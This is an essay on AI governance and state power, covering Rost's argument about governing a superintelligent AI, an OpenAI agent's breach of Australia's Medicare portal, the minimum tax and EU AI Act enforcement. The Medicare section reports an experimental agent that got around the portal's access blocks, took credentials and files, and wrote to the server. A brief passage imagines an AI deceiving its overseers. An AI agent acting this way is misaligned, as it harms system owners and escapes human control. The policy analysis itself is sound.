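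American chip policy could also lengthen the lag, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many of the leading open models. According to Johnson, the bureau wants the November rule to make it harder for companies in "countries of concern" to train advanced models. If the rule succeeds, users in Brazil and France may have fewer good alternatives to American companies. Any developer, Chinese or American, can also decide not to publish its next model. People could keep the copies they already had, but these would fall further behind each month.

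### When the checks depend on the same expertise

Courts, legislatures and outside evaluators could all help control whoever grants access to AI. In the preprint *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that such checks would fail together if the governed were far less capable than whoever governed them. Rost tests first existing unelected bodies, and then a hypothetical superintelligent AI with authority over a limited field, against six requirements: legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct or shut down an authority, non-domination, limits on its scope, and resilience.

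Rost finds serious failures in four of the six in the AI's case. Better institutions might limit the AI's scope and make the system resilient. But Rost thinks two problems need new theory: citizens could not understand the AI's reasons, and they could not escape domination by something permanently more capable than themselves. The checks fail together because each depends on people being able to tell what the authority is doing and how well.

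Suppose a court, a legislature and an evaluator each miss one dangerous decision in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But if the court and the legislature rely on the evaluator's report, they will miss whatever the evaluator misses, so all three will miss one in ten and the two extra checks will make no difference.

Rost's conclusion about non-domination is less convincing, because republicans have never required citizens to be as clever as those who govern them. A patient who understands little about surgery can still refuse an operation or choose another surgeon. Similarly, people might control a very capable AI if they could reliably switch it off and independently judge its results. But a surgeon who could deceive every patient and every other surgeon would escape this control, and Rost is right to worry that a superintelligent AI could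 do something similar.

The argument also applies only partly to today's companies and governments. The people who run OpenAI and the Commerce Department are not superintelligent, and a court can order them to explain themselves in terms a judge can understand. Their main advantage is information that others lack, and the law can require them to share it.

That advantage could grow if they alone have the best models. A regulator might need a model as capable as Astra to check what Astra had done, and might have to ask OpenAI for it. If the company could choose which version the regulator used, or withdraw it during a dispute, every court and newspaper that relied on the regulator's findings would depend on the company too. Public bodies would be in a stronger position if they had a legal right to use the models they examine, their own computers to run them on, and more than one team to do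 the work.

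## The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In September 2026 the Australian government learned from OpenAI that one of the company's AI agents had broken into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service three months earlier. This government website provides figures on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The harm was small, but the case is a good test for Pettit and Bellamy. Australia has most of what they ask of a state, including free elections, an active parliament and capable security agencies, but it still depended on a foreign company to tell it about the break-in.

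### What the agent took, and who knew

OpenAI was testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to use published statistics to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the portal blocked access to some information, the agent found a way around the restrictions. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) repeats OpenAI's account that the agent obtained internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. The agent also wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records.

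In November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Most of the dates below come from those documents, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in Australia | Event | Who learned of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in California) | The agent enters the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident while reviewing old test runs | OpenAI's security team |
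| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | Nobody new, because the email goes unread |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, reads the email | The agency's security team |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and reports it | The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber defence |
| About 19 September | Word reaches senior levels of government | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute |
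| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | The public |

OpenAI has a fair excuse for the first eight weeks, because it did not know what its agent had done. It began the review only after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The next four weeks are much harder to excuse. The flaw was still there when Services Australia tested the portal in September, so for a month OpenAI knew a way into a government server that the people responsible for the server did not know about. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

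OpenAI also had more direct contacts in the Australian government than a public inbox. Emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) show that in August 2025 an OpenAI employee was collecting ministers' quotes for a press release about the company's new office in New South Wales. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman about a week before the notice arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

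The first accounts of the damage were too reassuring. OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that there was no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but at the end of the month it said the model had retrieved some. Marles called the agents' visits to three other government websites "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later said its agents had used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system in Victoria, and had received logs and configuration data from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. The company then added a fifth site, the New South Wales parks service's record of past fires, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*.

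### A hearing and a promised law

Albanese complained directly to Altman and told reporters that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government. The company apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared in Sydney before a parliamentary committee on AI. Altman had declined to attend (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

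Kwon told the committee that OpenAI's response "was not good enough". He said the company had wanted to understand the facts first, and its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to raise with other technical people. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI would now notify people at once, even if it had only partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that the company had recently told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

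The federal police did less. They told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime (HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*), though the government could have reported one itself. Australian law forbids computer intrusion, and a government taskforce set out to consider whether anyone had committed an offence, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. But the main federal offence of unauthorised access requires a person to intend the access and know it is unauthorised, which is hard to show when a company did not know what its agent was doing.

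On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by government agencies. He promised a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on AI companies that broke safety rules, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review also suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm their models cause. This would avoid having to prove that someone intended the intrusion.

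None of this was law by the start of December. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027, and the recommendation on reporting is only to "consider" a mandatory system. OpenAI will face no criminal penalty for the June breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which cites the *Guardian*.

### What Australia could compel

Australia had plenty of power over its own officials. The government tabled the emails after Fatima Payman, a senator who had left the governing party in 2024, asked for them. The Signals Directorate could examine the server without anyone's permission.

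It had much less power over OpenAI. A parliamentary committee can summon people in Australia, but it had no practical way to bring Altman from California. Some operators of critical infrastructure must already report cyber incidents, as an Australian minister explained in CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial*, and many organisations must report serious leaks of personal information. Both duties fall on the organisation that suffers the breach, which cannot report a breach it has not noticed. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that notifying was at their own discretion, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*.

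OpenAI also held most of the evidence. The server could show what an intruder had done there, but only OpenAI's records could show what task the agent had and which other systems its agents had entered. The company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of data for such incidents. Kwon said OpenAI had found no further cases in Australia. Anthropic had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no cases at all. Both companies may be right, but Australia could not check their findings.

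Even so, OpenAI had good reasons to cooperate. AI companies wanted Australia to loosen its copyright rules so that they could train models on books and music, but the government had refused. The breach also brought closer scrutiny of data centre approvals, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Australia's influence came largely from decisions it had not yet made, so Albanese could speak frankly to Altman without much fear of the consequences. Once the story was public, OpenAI also had more to gain from apologising than from staying silent.

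### The five questions

1. Who could interfere, and at what cost? OpenAI's agent could read and write files on a government server, and the company paid for this in embarrassment and the expense of its review. On Pettit's account the breach itself is a doubtful case of domination, because in June OpenAI did not know that it had this power. By August it knew, and could decide when Australia would find out, or whether it would.

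2. Could the affected people's own state stop it? Australia failed to notice the breach, let alone stop it. Once Services Australia had read the email, it began repairs within days.

3. Was that state answerable to them? Yes, to a large extent. But the tabled messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready to. It was reasonable to wait until the agency had secured the server, though ministers also had an interest in telling the story first.

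4. Could affected persons bring the matter before a body obliged to decide? They could not do so while they knew nothing about it. Afterwards anyone could report a suspected crime or write to the inquiry, but neither the police nor the committee had to decide whether OpenAI had wronged them.

5. What checked the body that did the checking? The committee sat in public and included members from several parties, all of whom answer to voters. The review is more worrying. Services Australia helped to carry it out, although it was the agency that had missed both the intrusion and, for a day and a half, the email. The government has not published the findings, and Albanese suggested that this was for reasons of national security. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how severely the agency judged itself.

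### Two views of the hearing

A statist can point out that no individual Australian could have brought Kwon to Sydney. He came because an elected government and its parliament were angry, and while there he publicly promised to behave differently. OpenAI had waited about four weeks to report the Medicare breach, but it reported the later one in New South Wales within two days. Real-time monitoring also helped, so political pressure was only part of the reason. For Bellamy, the tabled emails would matter as much as the hearing, because voters could use them to judge their own ministers.

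But the hearing was possible only because OpenAI sent the email. In the weeks before it did, the company deliberated about something that concerned Australians, and no Australian could take part. A transnational republican would see this as a failure of the democratic minimum. Closer parliamentary scrutiny would not have helped, since a committee cannot ask about an incident that its government does not know about.

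The transnational argument is stronger when applied beyond the Medicare case. The portal held no patient records, so it is hard to identify anyone the agent wronged. However, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. These organisations had no common forum where they could compare what OpenAI had told them, question the company together or ask it to change how it trains its agents. The Australian committee could ask such questions, but it had no authority to speak for organisations in other countries.

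If an agent had copied medical histories, patients would also need to be able to bring their own claims, because a government that hopes for new data centres might give up those claims to get them. Nicaragua's government did this when it needed American help.

### Would another country have obtained as much?

If the portal had belonged to Samoa, OpenAI would probably have sent a similar email, since sending one takes almost no effort. But Services Australia has a security centre that operates day and night, and it still needed five days after the email arrived to confirm the flaw. A small health ministry might have nobody who could confirm such a flaw, and would have to rely on OpenAI's account of what its agent had accessed. In Australia's case, OpenAI's account changed within three weeks. Australia is spending 83.5 million Australian dollars between 2024 and 2028 on cyber security in South-East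 Asia and the Pacific, partly to train public servants there.

Samoa would also find it harder to get an executive to attend a hearing. Canada received a response somewhat like Australia's, but it too is a rich country where OpenAI wants to do business. After Canadian ministers met OpenAI to discuss violent users, the company wrote to one of them, Evan Solomon, about changes to its rules on referring cases to the police. Small states could improve their chances by acting together, as Pettit recommends. The Pacific Islands Forum, which includes Samoa and Australia, could invite a company to answer to all its members at once.

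An authoritarian government with land, electricity and money to offer for data centres might get more than Australia did, but its citizens would probably get much less. The government could keep the company's notice secret and punish anyone who leaked it, and it would have a strong motive to do so if the agent had come across evidence of official wrongdoing. Pettit and Bellamy can rightly reply that this is a reason to want representative government everywhere, but that reply does not help people who lack it.

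### A duty to report across borders

Kwon said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches in Australia and other countries. Suppose a rule had required developers to notify the affected organisation and its national cyber agency within 72 hours of finding that their AI had entered a system without permission. European data protection law sets the same limit for reporting many breaches of personal data to a regulator. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by about 15 August, 26 days before it did, and the agency would have been expecting such notices. The rule would not have prevented the breach or shortened the eight weeks OpenAI took to discover it.

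A duty to report only known breaches could discourage companies from searching their records, because a company that never searches has nothing to report. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it looked back through its records. Developers would therefore also need a duty to keep records and monitor their agents, and outside inspectors would have to check that they did. Protecting companies that report promptly, as the Australian review proposes, would also help, provided that it did not excuse them for the original breach.

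Enforcement is harder. If every country passes its own law, companies will focus on the countries whose penalties they fear. The United States could protect smaller countries by requiring American developers to notify foreign as well as American victims, and fining those that did not. Samoa could then complain to an American regulator, although that regulator would answer only to Americans. A treaty would put Samoa in a stronger position. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments agreed on a convention that requires a state to notify others promptly if a nuclear accident may affect them. A similar convention for AI could oblige each state to impose a duty to notify victims on its own developers, and let an affected state take a dispute to arbitration.

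Statists could accept all of this, because states would make the rules and receive the reports. Bohman would want the people affected to receive the reports too. An international body could publish each report once the organisation concerned had fixed the flaw, and consider individuals' requests for further investigation. Patients could then learn from a report that an agent had copied their records, and ask for an investigation, even if their government preferred to say nothing.

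## States acting together against powerful firms: the minimum tax and the EU AI Act

A large company has little reason to fear a penalty from Samoa, but it cannot easily ignore dozens of countries that apply the same rule. Pettit and Bellamy both expect states to cooperate in this way against private power. The most ambitious attempt so far is the minimum tax of 15 per cent that many countries have applied since 2024 to multinational groups with annual revenue above 750 million euros.

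### Why each country cuts its tax

Multinational groups can choose, within limits, where to report their profits. Suppose a group has a profit of 100 that it could report in either of two countries. Both charge 20 per cent, so it splits the profit evenly and each country collects 10. If one country cuts its rate to 15 per cent, it attracts the whole profit and collects 15. The other then collects nothing, so it cuts its rate to 15 per cent too, the group splits its profit again, and each country collects 7.5. Either could now collect 10 by cutting its rate to 10 per cent. Both governments would have preferred to stay at 20 per cent, but a government that keeps that rate while the other cuts collects nothing.

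Much tax competition happens without the threats to relocate that worry Pettit, because governments can guess what companies will do and cut their rates in advance. A minimum rate helps whether or not companies make threats, because it removes much of what they would save by moving.

### Who collects the missing tax

Suppose a group reports a profit of 100 in a country that taxes it at only 5 per cent. The group pays 5, which is 10 short of the minimum. RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises*, a guide by an accounting firm, gives the order in which governments may collect the difference:

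1. The low-tax country may collect the 10 itself through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it does not, the country where the group has its parent company may collect it under the "income inclusion rule".
3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates may collect it under the "undertaxed profits rule".

The actual top-up is often smaller, because a group may leave out some profit in proportion to its wages, buildings and equipment in the country. If it left out 20, the top-up would be 10 per cent of the remaining 80, or 8.

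Without any exclusion, the low-tax country receives 5 if it leaves the top-up to others and 15 if it collects everything itself. The corporate group pays 15 either way, so a country that undercuts the minimum tax attracts no firms and loses revenue to other treasuries. This makes the arrangement more stable than the copper producers' coalition, whose members could gain by breaking it. Not every country has to join, as long as enough of those with firms' headquarters and customers do.

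Ireland, which had taxed trading profits at 12.5 per cent since 2003, joined the agreement in October 2021 only after the other countries changed "at least 15 per cent" to "15 per cent". It now gains revenue from the tax. Its finance minister, Simon Harris, expects the higher rate to bring in 5 billion euros in 2027 and about 3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Ireland also collected a record 10.8 billion euros in corporate tax in November 2026, though The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026) links this partly to unexpectedly good earnings at technology companies.

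### What the tax has raised

In July 2026 Leigh Thomas of Reuters reported that more than 60 countries and territories had implemented the minimum tax rules. The OECD, which runs the negotiations, estimated that the tax raised between 79 and 109 billion euros in 2024, or 2.4 to 3.4 per cent of the world's corporate income tax.

This is an estimate, not a count of receipts, from *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, an OECD working paper that uses published accounts to compare groups just above the 750 million threshold with groups just below it. Effective tax rates rose by one to two percentage points for groups above the threshold, and the researchers found no sign that these groups had cut investment or jobs. The comparison is sensible, but a group with revenue of 800 million may not respond to tax in the same way as Apple or Microsoft.

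Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours low taxes, is unimpressed by the minimum tax. In *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* (2026), he counts only about 55 participating jurisdictions and notes that the first year's revenue was about a third of what the OECD had projected in 2023. He also expects investment to fall by about 8 per cent and thinks, reasonably, that one year is too soon to be reassured about it. But even if investment does fall, voters may still think better schools are worth it, and the minimum tax lets them make that choice with less fear that a neighbouring state will undercut them.

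Michel also argues that countries could have achieved much the same by separately taxing the foreign profits of their own companies. But a country that does this alone gives its companies a reason to leave. In the 2010s several American companies, including the medical device maker Medtronic, moved their legal headquarters to Ireland, partly for tax reasons. Moving saves a company much less tax if the new country applies the same minimum.

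### The American exemption

The Biden administration had helped negotiate the 2021 agreement, but Congress never put it into law. In January 2025 President Trump declared by executive order that it did not apply in the United States, and promised to retaliate against countries that used it to tax American firms (Insurance Journal, *G7 Agrees to Avoid Higher Taxes for US and UK Companies*, 2025). That spring, Republicans in Congress drafted Section 899, which would have put surcharges on investors from countries whose taxes the United States considered discriminatory, according to IBFD (2025), a tax research organisation.

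The threat worked within weeks. On 28 June the G7 (2025), a group of seven rich democracies that includes the United States, published a statement describing an American proposal for a "side-by-side" system. It would exempt corporate groups with an American parent from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, since they already paid a minimum tax at home. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, asked Congress to drop Section 899, and the G7 called its removal "crucial" to the understanding among its members, as CPA Practice Advisor (2025) reported.

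In January 2026 the 147 members of the OECD's wider tax forum agreed to a package that "implements the G7's June 2025 political agreement", according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026). Other countries can qualify for the same treatment as the United States, but none did at that point (RSM 2026). American groups still have to pay domestic top-up taxes in the countries where they report their profits (EY 2026).

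In Pettit's terms, the United States replaced other states' option of taxing American groups with the option of taxing them and seeing their own investors pay a surcharge. Business at OECD, which advises the OECD on behalf of companies, welcomed the deal partly because it "averts potential retaliatory tax measures", according to Bloomberg Government's *New Global Tax Deal Delivers Clarity, OECD’s Business Group Says* (2026). The other 140 members then had to consider terms that seven governments had largely settled. They could have refused, but each would have risked being blamed for reviving the dispute.

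But the Americans had a reasonable complaint. Under the undertaxed profits rule, foreign governments could have taxed profits that an American company made in America, if tax credits passed by Congress brought its rate there below 15 per cent. Congress could fairly object to other parliaments undoing its policies. It might have won the exemption by argument alone, because, as Michel points out, the United States has taxed its companies' low-taxed foreign earnings since 2017. But the other governments had to answer the argument under the threat of Section 899, so the negotiation was not straight talk in Pettit's sense.

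### How much did the coalition lose?

If the profit of 100 taxed at 5 per cent in the earlier example belonged to an American group, only the low-tax country and the United States could collect the further 10. If the low-tax country did not collect it, the American government might not either, because its rules let a company average the tax rates on its foreign income. If the same group also earned 100 in Germany and paid 30 on it, its average rate would be 17.5 per cent and it might owe nothing more.

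The low-tax country therefore has a new reason to drop its top-up tax. Suppose it hosts 300 of profit from American groups and 100 from other groups, all taxed at 5 per cent. Topping this up to the 15 per cent minimum raises 40. If the country drops the top-up, the American groups save up to 30 and may bring more business in return. The other groups save nothing, because their home countries would collect the other 10 instead. The country cannot keep the tax and exempt only the American groups, since City AM's *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump’s exemption* notes that a domestic top-up counts under the rules only if it does not discriminate. The newspaper sees a risk that countries with mostly American investment will abandon the tax altogether. Ireland has a great deal of American investment, but so far it has preferred to keep the revenue.

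The coalition seems to have kept most of the benefit. The OECD now expects the tax to raise 91 to 155 billion dollars a year with the American exemption, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026), down from the 155 to 192 billion it expected in January 2024 (OECD 2024). The exemption accounts for only part of the drop, because the newer estimate also uses better data and reflects how many countries have actually joined. The OECD (2026) still expects the tax to reduce profit shifting by 23 to 45 per cent.

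The minimum tax survived where each country could apply it to profits within its own borders, but not where it depended on countries taxing a strong state's companies for profits earned elsewhere. Pettit's coalitions are therefore more useful than Wood's objection to a voluntary league suggests. But a coalition facing a great power does better when its members can keep the benefits of cooperation without that power's consent.

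### The EU's powers over AI models

The European Union can go further, because its 27 members share a law, a regulator and a court. Its AI Act sets rules for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules. The office can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require the provider to reduce a risk, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Borak's *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (2026).

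Australia had none of these powers over OpenAI after the Medicare breach. In Europe, providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers, including cyberattacks and the loss of human control. They must notify the European Commission as soon as they know they are developing such a model (European Commission, 2026), so European officials can ask questions before anything has gone wrong.

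The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 50 billion euros could therefore be fined up to 1.5 billion, which is about eleven days' turnover. If the company made an extra 2 billion by releasing a model before it had properly assessed the risks, it would still be 500 million better off after paying the maximum fine.

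Losing the EU market would hurt the company much more than a fine. If a fifth of its sales were in the EU, a ban on all its models would cost it 10 billion euros a year. But officials would hesitate to impose a ban because it would also take the models away from European hospitals and businesses that rely on them. A fine is easier to impose because users lose nothing. The company can also threaten to leave before officials act. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because it found the regulatory environment too unpredictable. Such threats become more effective as Europeans depend more on a few foreign models.

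In its first formal use of the new powers, the AI Office sent requests for information to more than 30 providers, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. It had already spent a year discussing risk assessments with companies, most of which had signed a voluntary code of practice. Requests backed by a possible fine are a considerable advance on the evaluator programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI set up for themselves, because the company does not decide what the AI Office may ask.

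### Who controls the AI Office?

Bellamy would ask whether elected governments can correct the AI Office if it misuses its powers. They have more control over it than over the EU's Court of Justice, because changing an ordinary law does not require every state to agree. In 2026 governments and the European Parliament changed the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, they postponed the rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into products that the EU already regulates. Legislators can evidently revise the law, though this change delayed protection for people and gave companies more time.

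National parliaments have much less influence over individual cases. The Commission decides whether to investigate or fine a company, and it negotiates trade with the United States for all member states. If the United States threatens tariffs, the Commission may be tempted to go easy on an American AI company to protect European car exports. Voters would find it hard to tell this from an honest decision that the evidence was weak. If the AI Office were outside the Commission and had to publish its reasons for closing a case, it could resist this temptation more easily, and concessions would be easier to detect.

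In 2025 the United States put pressure on the EU over its technology rules. In April the American mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice on AI. In August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. In December the American trade representative named European firms that might face restrictions in return, including Mistral, a French AI developer. A few days later the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had helped create the EU's digital laws, from entering the country. Most of this pressure concerned the EU's rules for online platforms, but the AI Act applies to several of the same companies.

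Brazil's experience suggests that such threats can be serious. EY reported that in July 2026 the United States put additional duties of 25 per cent on many Brazilian goods, after an investigation that covered digital trade and electronic payments, among other subjects. The EU is a much larger market than Brazil and can retaliate more effectively, but it depends on the United States for defence and on American companies for chips. The tax negotiations also showed that several rich democracies may give way together when they have enough to lose.

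### What could middle powers pool?

Countries that are neither superpowers nor very poor, often called middle powers, have similar reasons to work together. In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers had to act together, and mentioned AI as a field in which democracies should not have to choose between great powers and giant companies. Many governments have talked instead about national independence. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, quote a French government commission that saw France's lag in AI as a threat to its sovereignty, and an Indian minister who insisted on "our own sovereign AI". They also observe that Nvidia promotes its chips as a way to gain this independence. A country that buys them for this reason may come to depend on Nvidia instead of OpenAI.

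Governments could pool computing capacity, purchasing or regulation, and have gone furthest in Europe. More than 30 states take part in the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers and shares time on them among researchers and companies. Its largest machine, JUPITER, opened in Germany in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, less than a quarter of the number OpenAI used to train Astra. That is too few to produce a rival to the most capable models, but JUPITER can run and adapt open models for people who might otherwise have to rely on an American company.

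The EU's purchase of Covid vaccines is a precedent for governments buying together. In 2020 the Commission negotiated for all the member states, which promised not to negotiate separately with the same manufacturers. Small countries obtained vaccines on the same terms as Germany. But when AstraZeneca delivered far fewer doses than planned in early 2021, the Commission could do little except sue, because other customers wanted the same vaccine. An AI buyers' club could face the same problem. If ten governments each spent 200 million euros a year with a company that had a turnover of 50 billion, their combined 2 billion would be 4 per cent of its revenue. The company would not want to lose that money, but if it was short of computing capacity, it could sell the capacity those governments had been using to other customers.

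The AI Act is the strongest example of pooled regulation. A looser example began in November 2024, when nine countries and the European Commission launched an international network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that test AI systems. Its members included Australia, Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the United States. The institutes can test models together and compare their methods, but the network cannot order a company to provide a model. It would need laws like the EU's to become a coalition with power over AI companies.

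| What states pool | Leverage over AI companies | Free-riding | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Weak at first, but it gives users somewhere else to go | Members can shut out non-payers, though anyone can copy an open model trained on the machines | A member that leaves loses access, while the host country keeps the machine |
| Purchasing | Depends on how badly the company needs the sales | A member may accept a private discount | Easy when a contract ends |
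| Regulation | Strong if the market is large | A member may enforce the rules gently to attract companies | Very costly in the EU, but easy under a looser pact |

Regulation gives middle powers the most leverage for the least money, because they already control access to their markets. The EU has also dealt with one kind of free-riding. Under its data protection law, the country where a company has its European headquarters usually leads the investigation, and critics long accused Ireland of being too lenient with the technology companies based there. For general-purpose AI models, the EU's AI Office enforces the rules itself, so no member state can attract a developer by promising lax enforcement.

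Regulation cannot protect anyone against being cut off. When the American government made Anthropic switch off Fable, a European right to inspect the model would not have helped the customers who lost it. They needed another model and computers to run it on. Pooled computing capacity would help if the members bought the chips before a crisis and spread the machines over several countries. If one country hosted everything, the others would depend on its permission instead. Joint purchasing is the least reliable of the three, since the company can break up the group by offering its largest member a better price.

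### People outside the coalition

People outside a coalition sometimes benefit from it even though they cannot join. If the AI Office makes a company repair a dangerous model, the company will probably repair it for everyone, because maintaining two versions costs more than maintaining one. But the company may instead find it cheaper to add a safeguard only for European users.

The minimum tax does less for outsiders than one might expect. The country where a group reports its profit has the first claim on the missing tax, even if the group's customers are elsewhere. A Kenyan's subscription can therefore add to Irish tax revenue. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* stresses that developing countries can use domestic top-up taxes to protect their own revenue. These taxes help where companies report large profits, but raise nothing where companies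 report no profit. Critics quoted by Regfollower (2026), a tax news service, think the American exemption favours powerful multinationals and will shift support for reform from the OECD to the United Nations.

A coalition can also restrict the choices of countries that never joined it. A poor country with no port and few skilled workers may have used low taxes to attract investors, and other governments can now collect the difference between its rate and the minimum. Pettit has a good answer to part of this complaint, which is that undercutting everyone else cannot be a sovereign liberty because not every country can have lower taxes than the rest. The rules also still allow light taxation of profits that correspond to real buildings and wages. But how much they should allow is open to dispute, and a country outside the negotiations has to accept what others decided.

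Bohman would want the people of such a country to be able to raise the matter themselves. The AI Office's online complaint tool is a small step towards this. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), "natural and legal persons" can use it to report providers that the office supervises. The notice does not restrict the tool to Europeans, so a Kenyan teacher or a Samoan ministry could presumably use it without going through a European government. The Commission promises to treat the information confidentially, but the notice mentions no duty to decide the complaint. The EU could require the office to decide complaints from people who show that a model has harmed them, wherever they live, and to give them its reasons. Foreign complainants would then be entitled to an answer, though they would still have no vote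 on the AI Act.

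## Two routes to global AI rules: great-power agreements and the United Nations

The European Union makes AI rules for its own market, but in 2026 governments tried two routes that could lead to global rules. The United States made agreements with its leading AI companies and with China, while the United Nations set up a panel of scientists and an annual meeting on AI that every state can attend. The American and Chinese governments could restrain most of the companies that build the most capable AI, but they made their agreements without involving most of the people affected. The UN includes nearly every state but has no power to compel either government.

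### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models promised to have:

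1. controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. They did not accept any limits on the pace of development, although the employees had asked in their July letter for a way to impose such limits.

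Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. All six signatories run or represent American companies. Huang has since left Nvidia, and his successor has no legal duty to keep Huang's promise.

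The accord also lets each company decide how to keep its promises. It sets up no common auditor or single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. In the following weeks, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced programmes for outside evaluators. Both can claim to have kept the third promise, even though OpenAI retained more control over what its evaluators could see. The board committees may be weak too. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to check his company.

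The signatories accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. A law with the same four requirements would be much better, because a regulator could reject a friendly auditor or demand a missing report. For now, a company has more to fear from displeasing the president than from breaking the accord. His government had already used export controls in June to make Anthropic switch off its best models, and it could do something similar again without invoking the accord.

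### The US–China dialogue

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start talks on AI (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led the first round in the United States in September, during wider trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Holding the AI talks alongside trade negotiations was convenient because senior officials were already meeting, but it also makes it easier for either government to use AI safety as a bargaining chip over tariffs.

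Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* later gave the date as 27 November, but neither government seems to have published an account of that round. Bessent had said earlier in the month that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued that they should go further and discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

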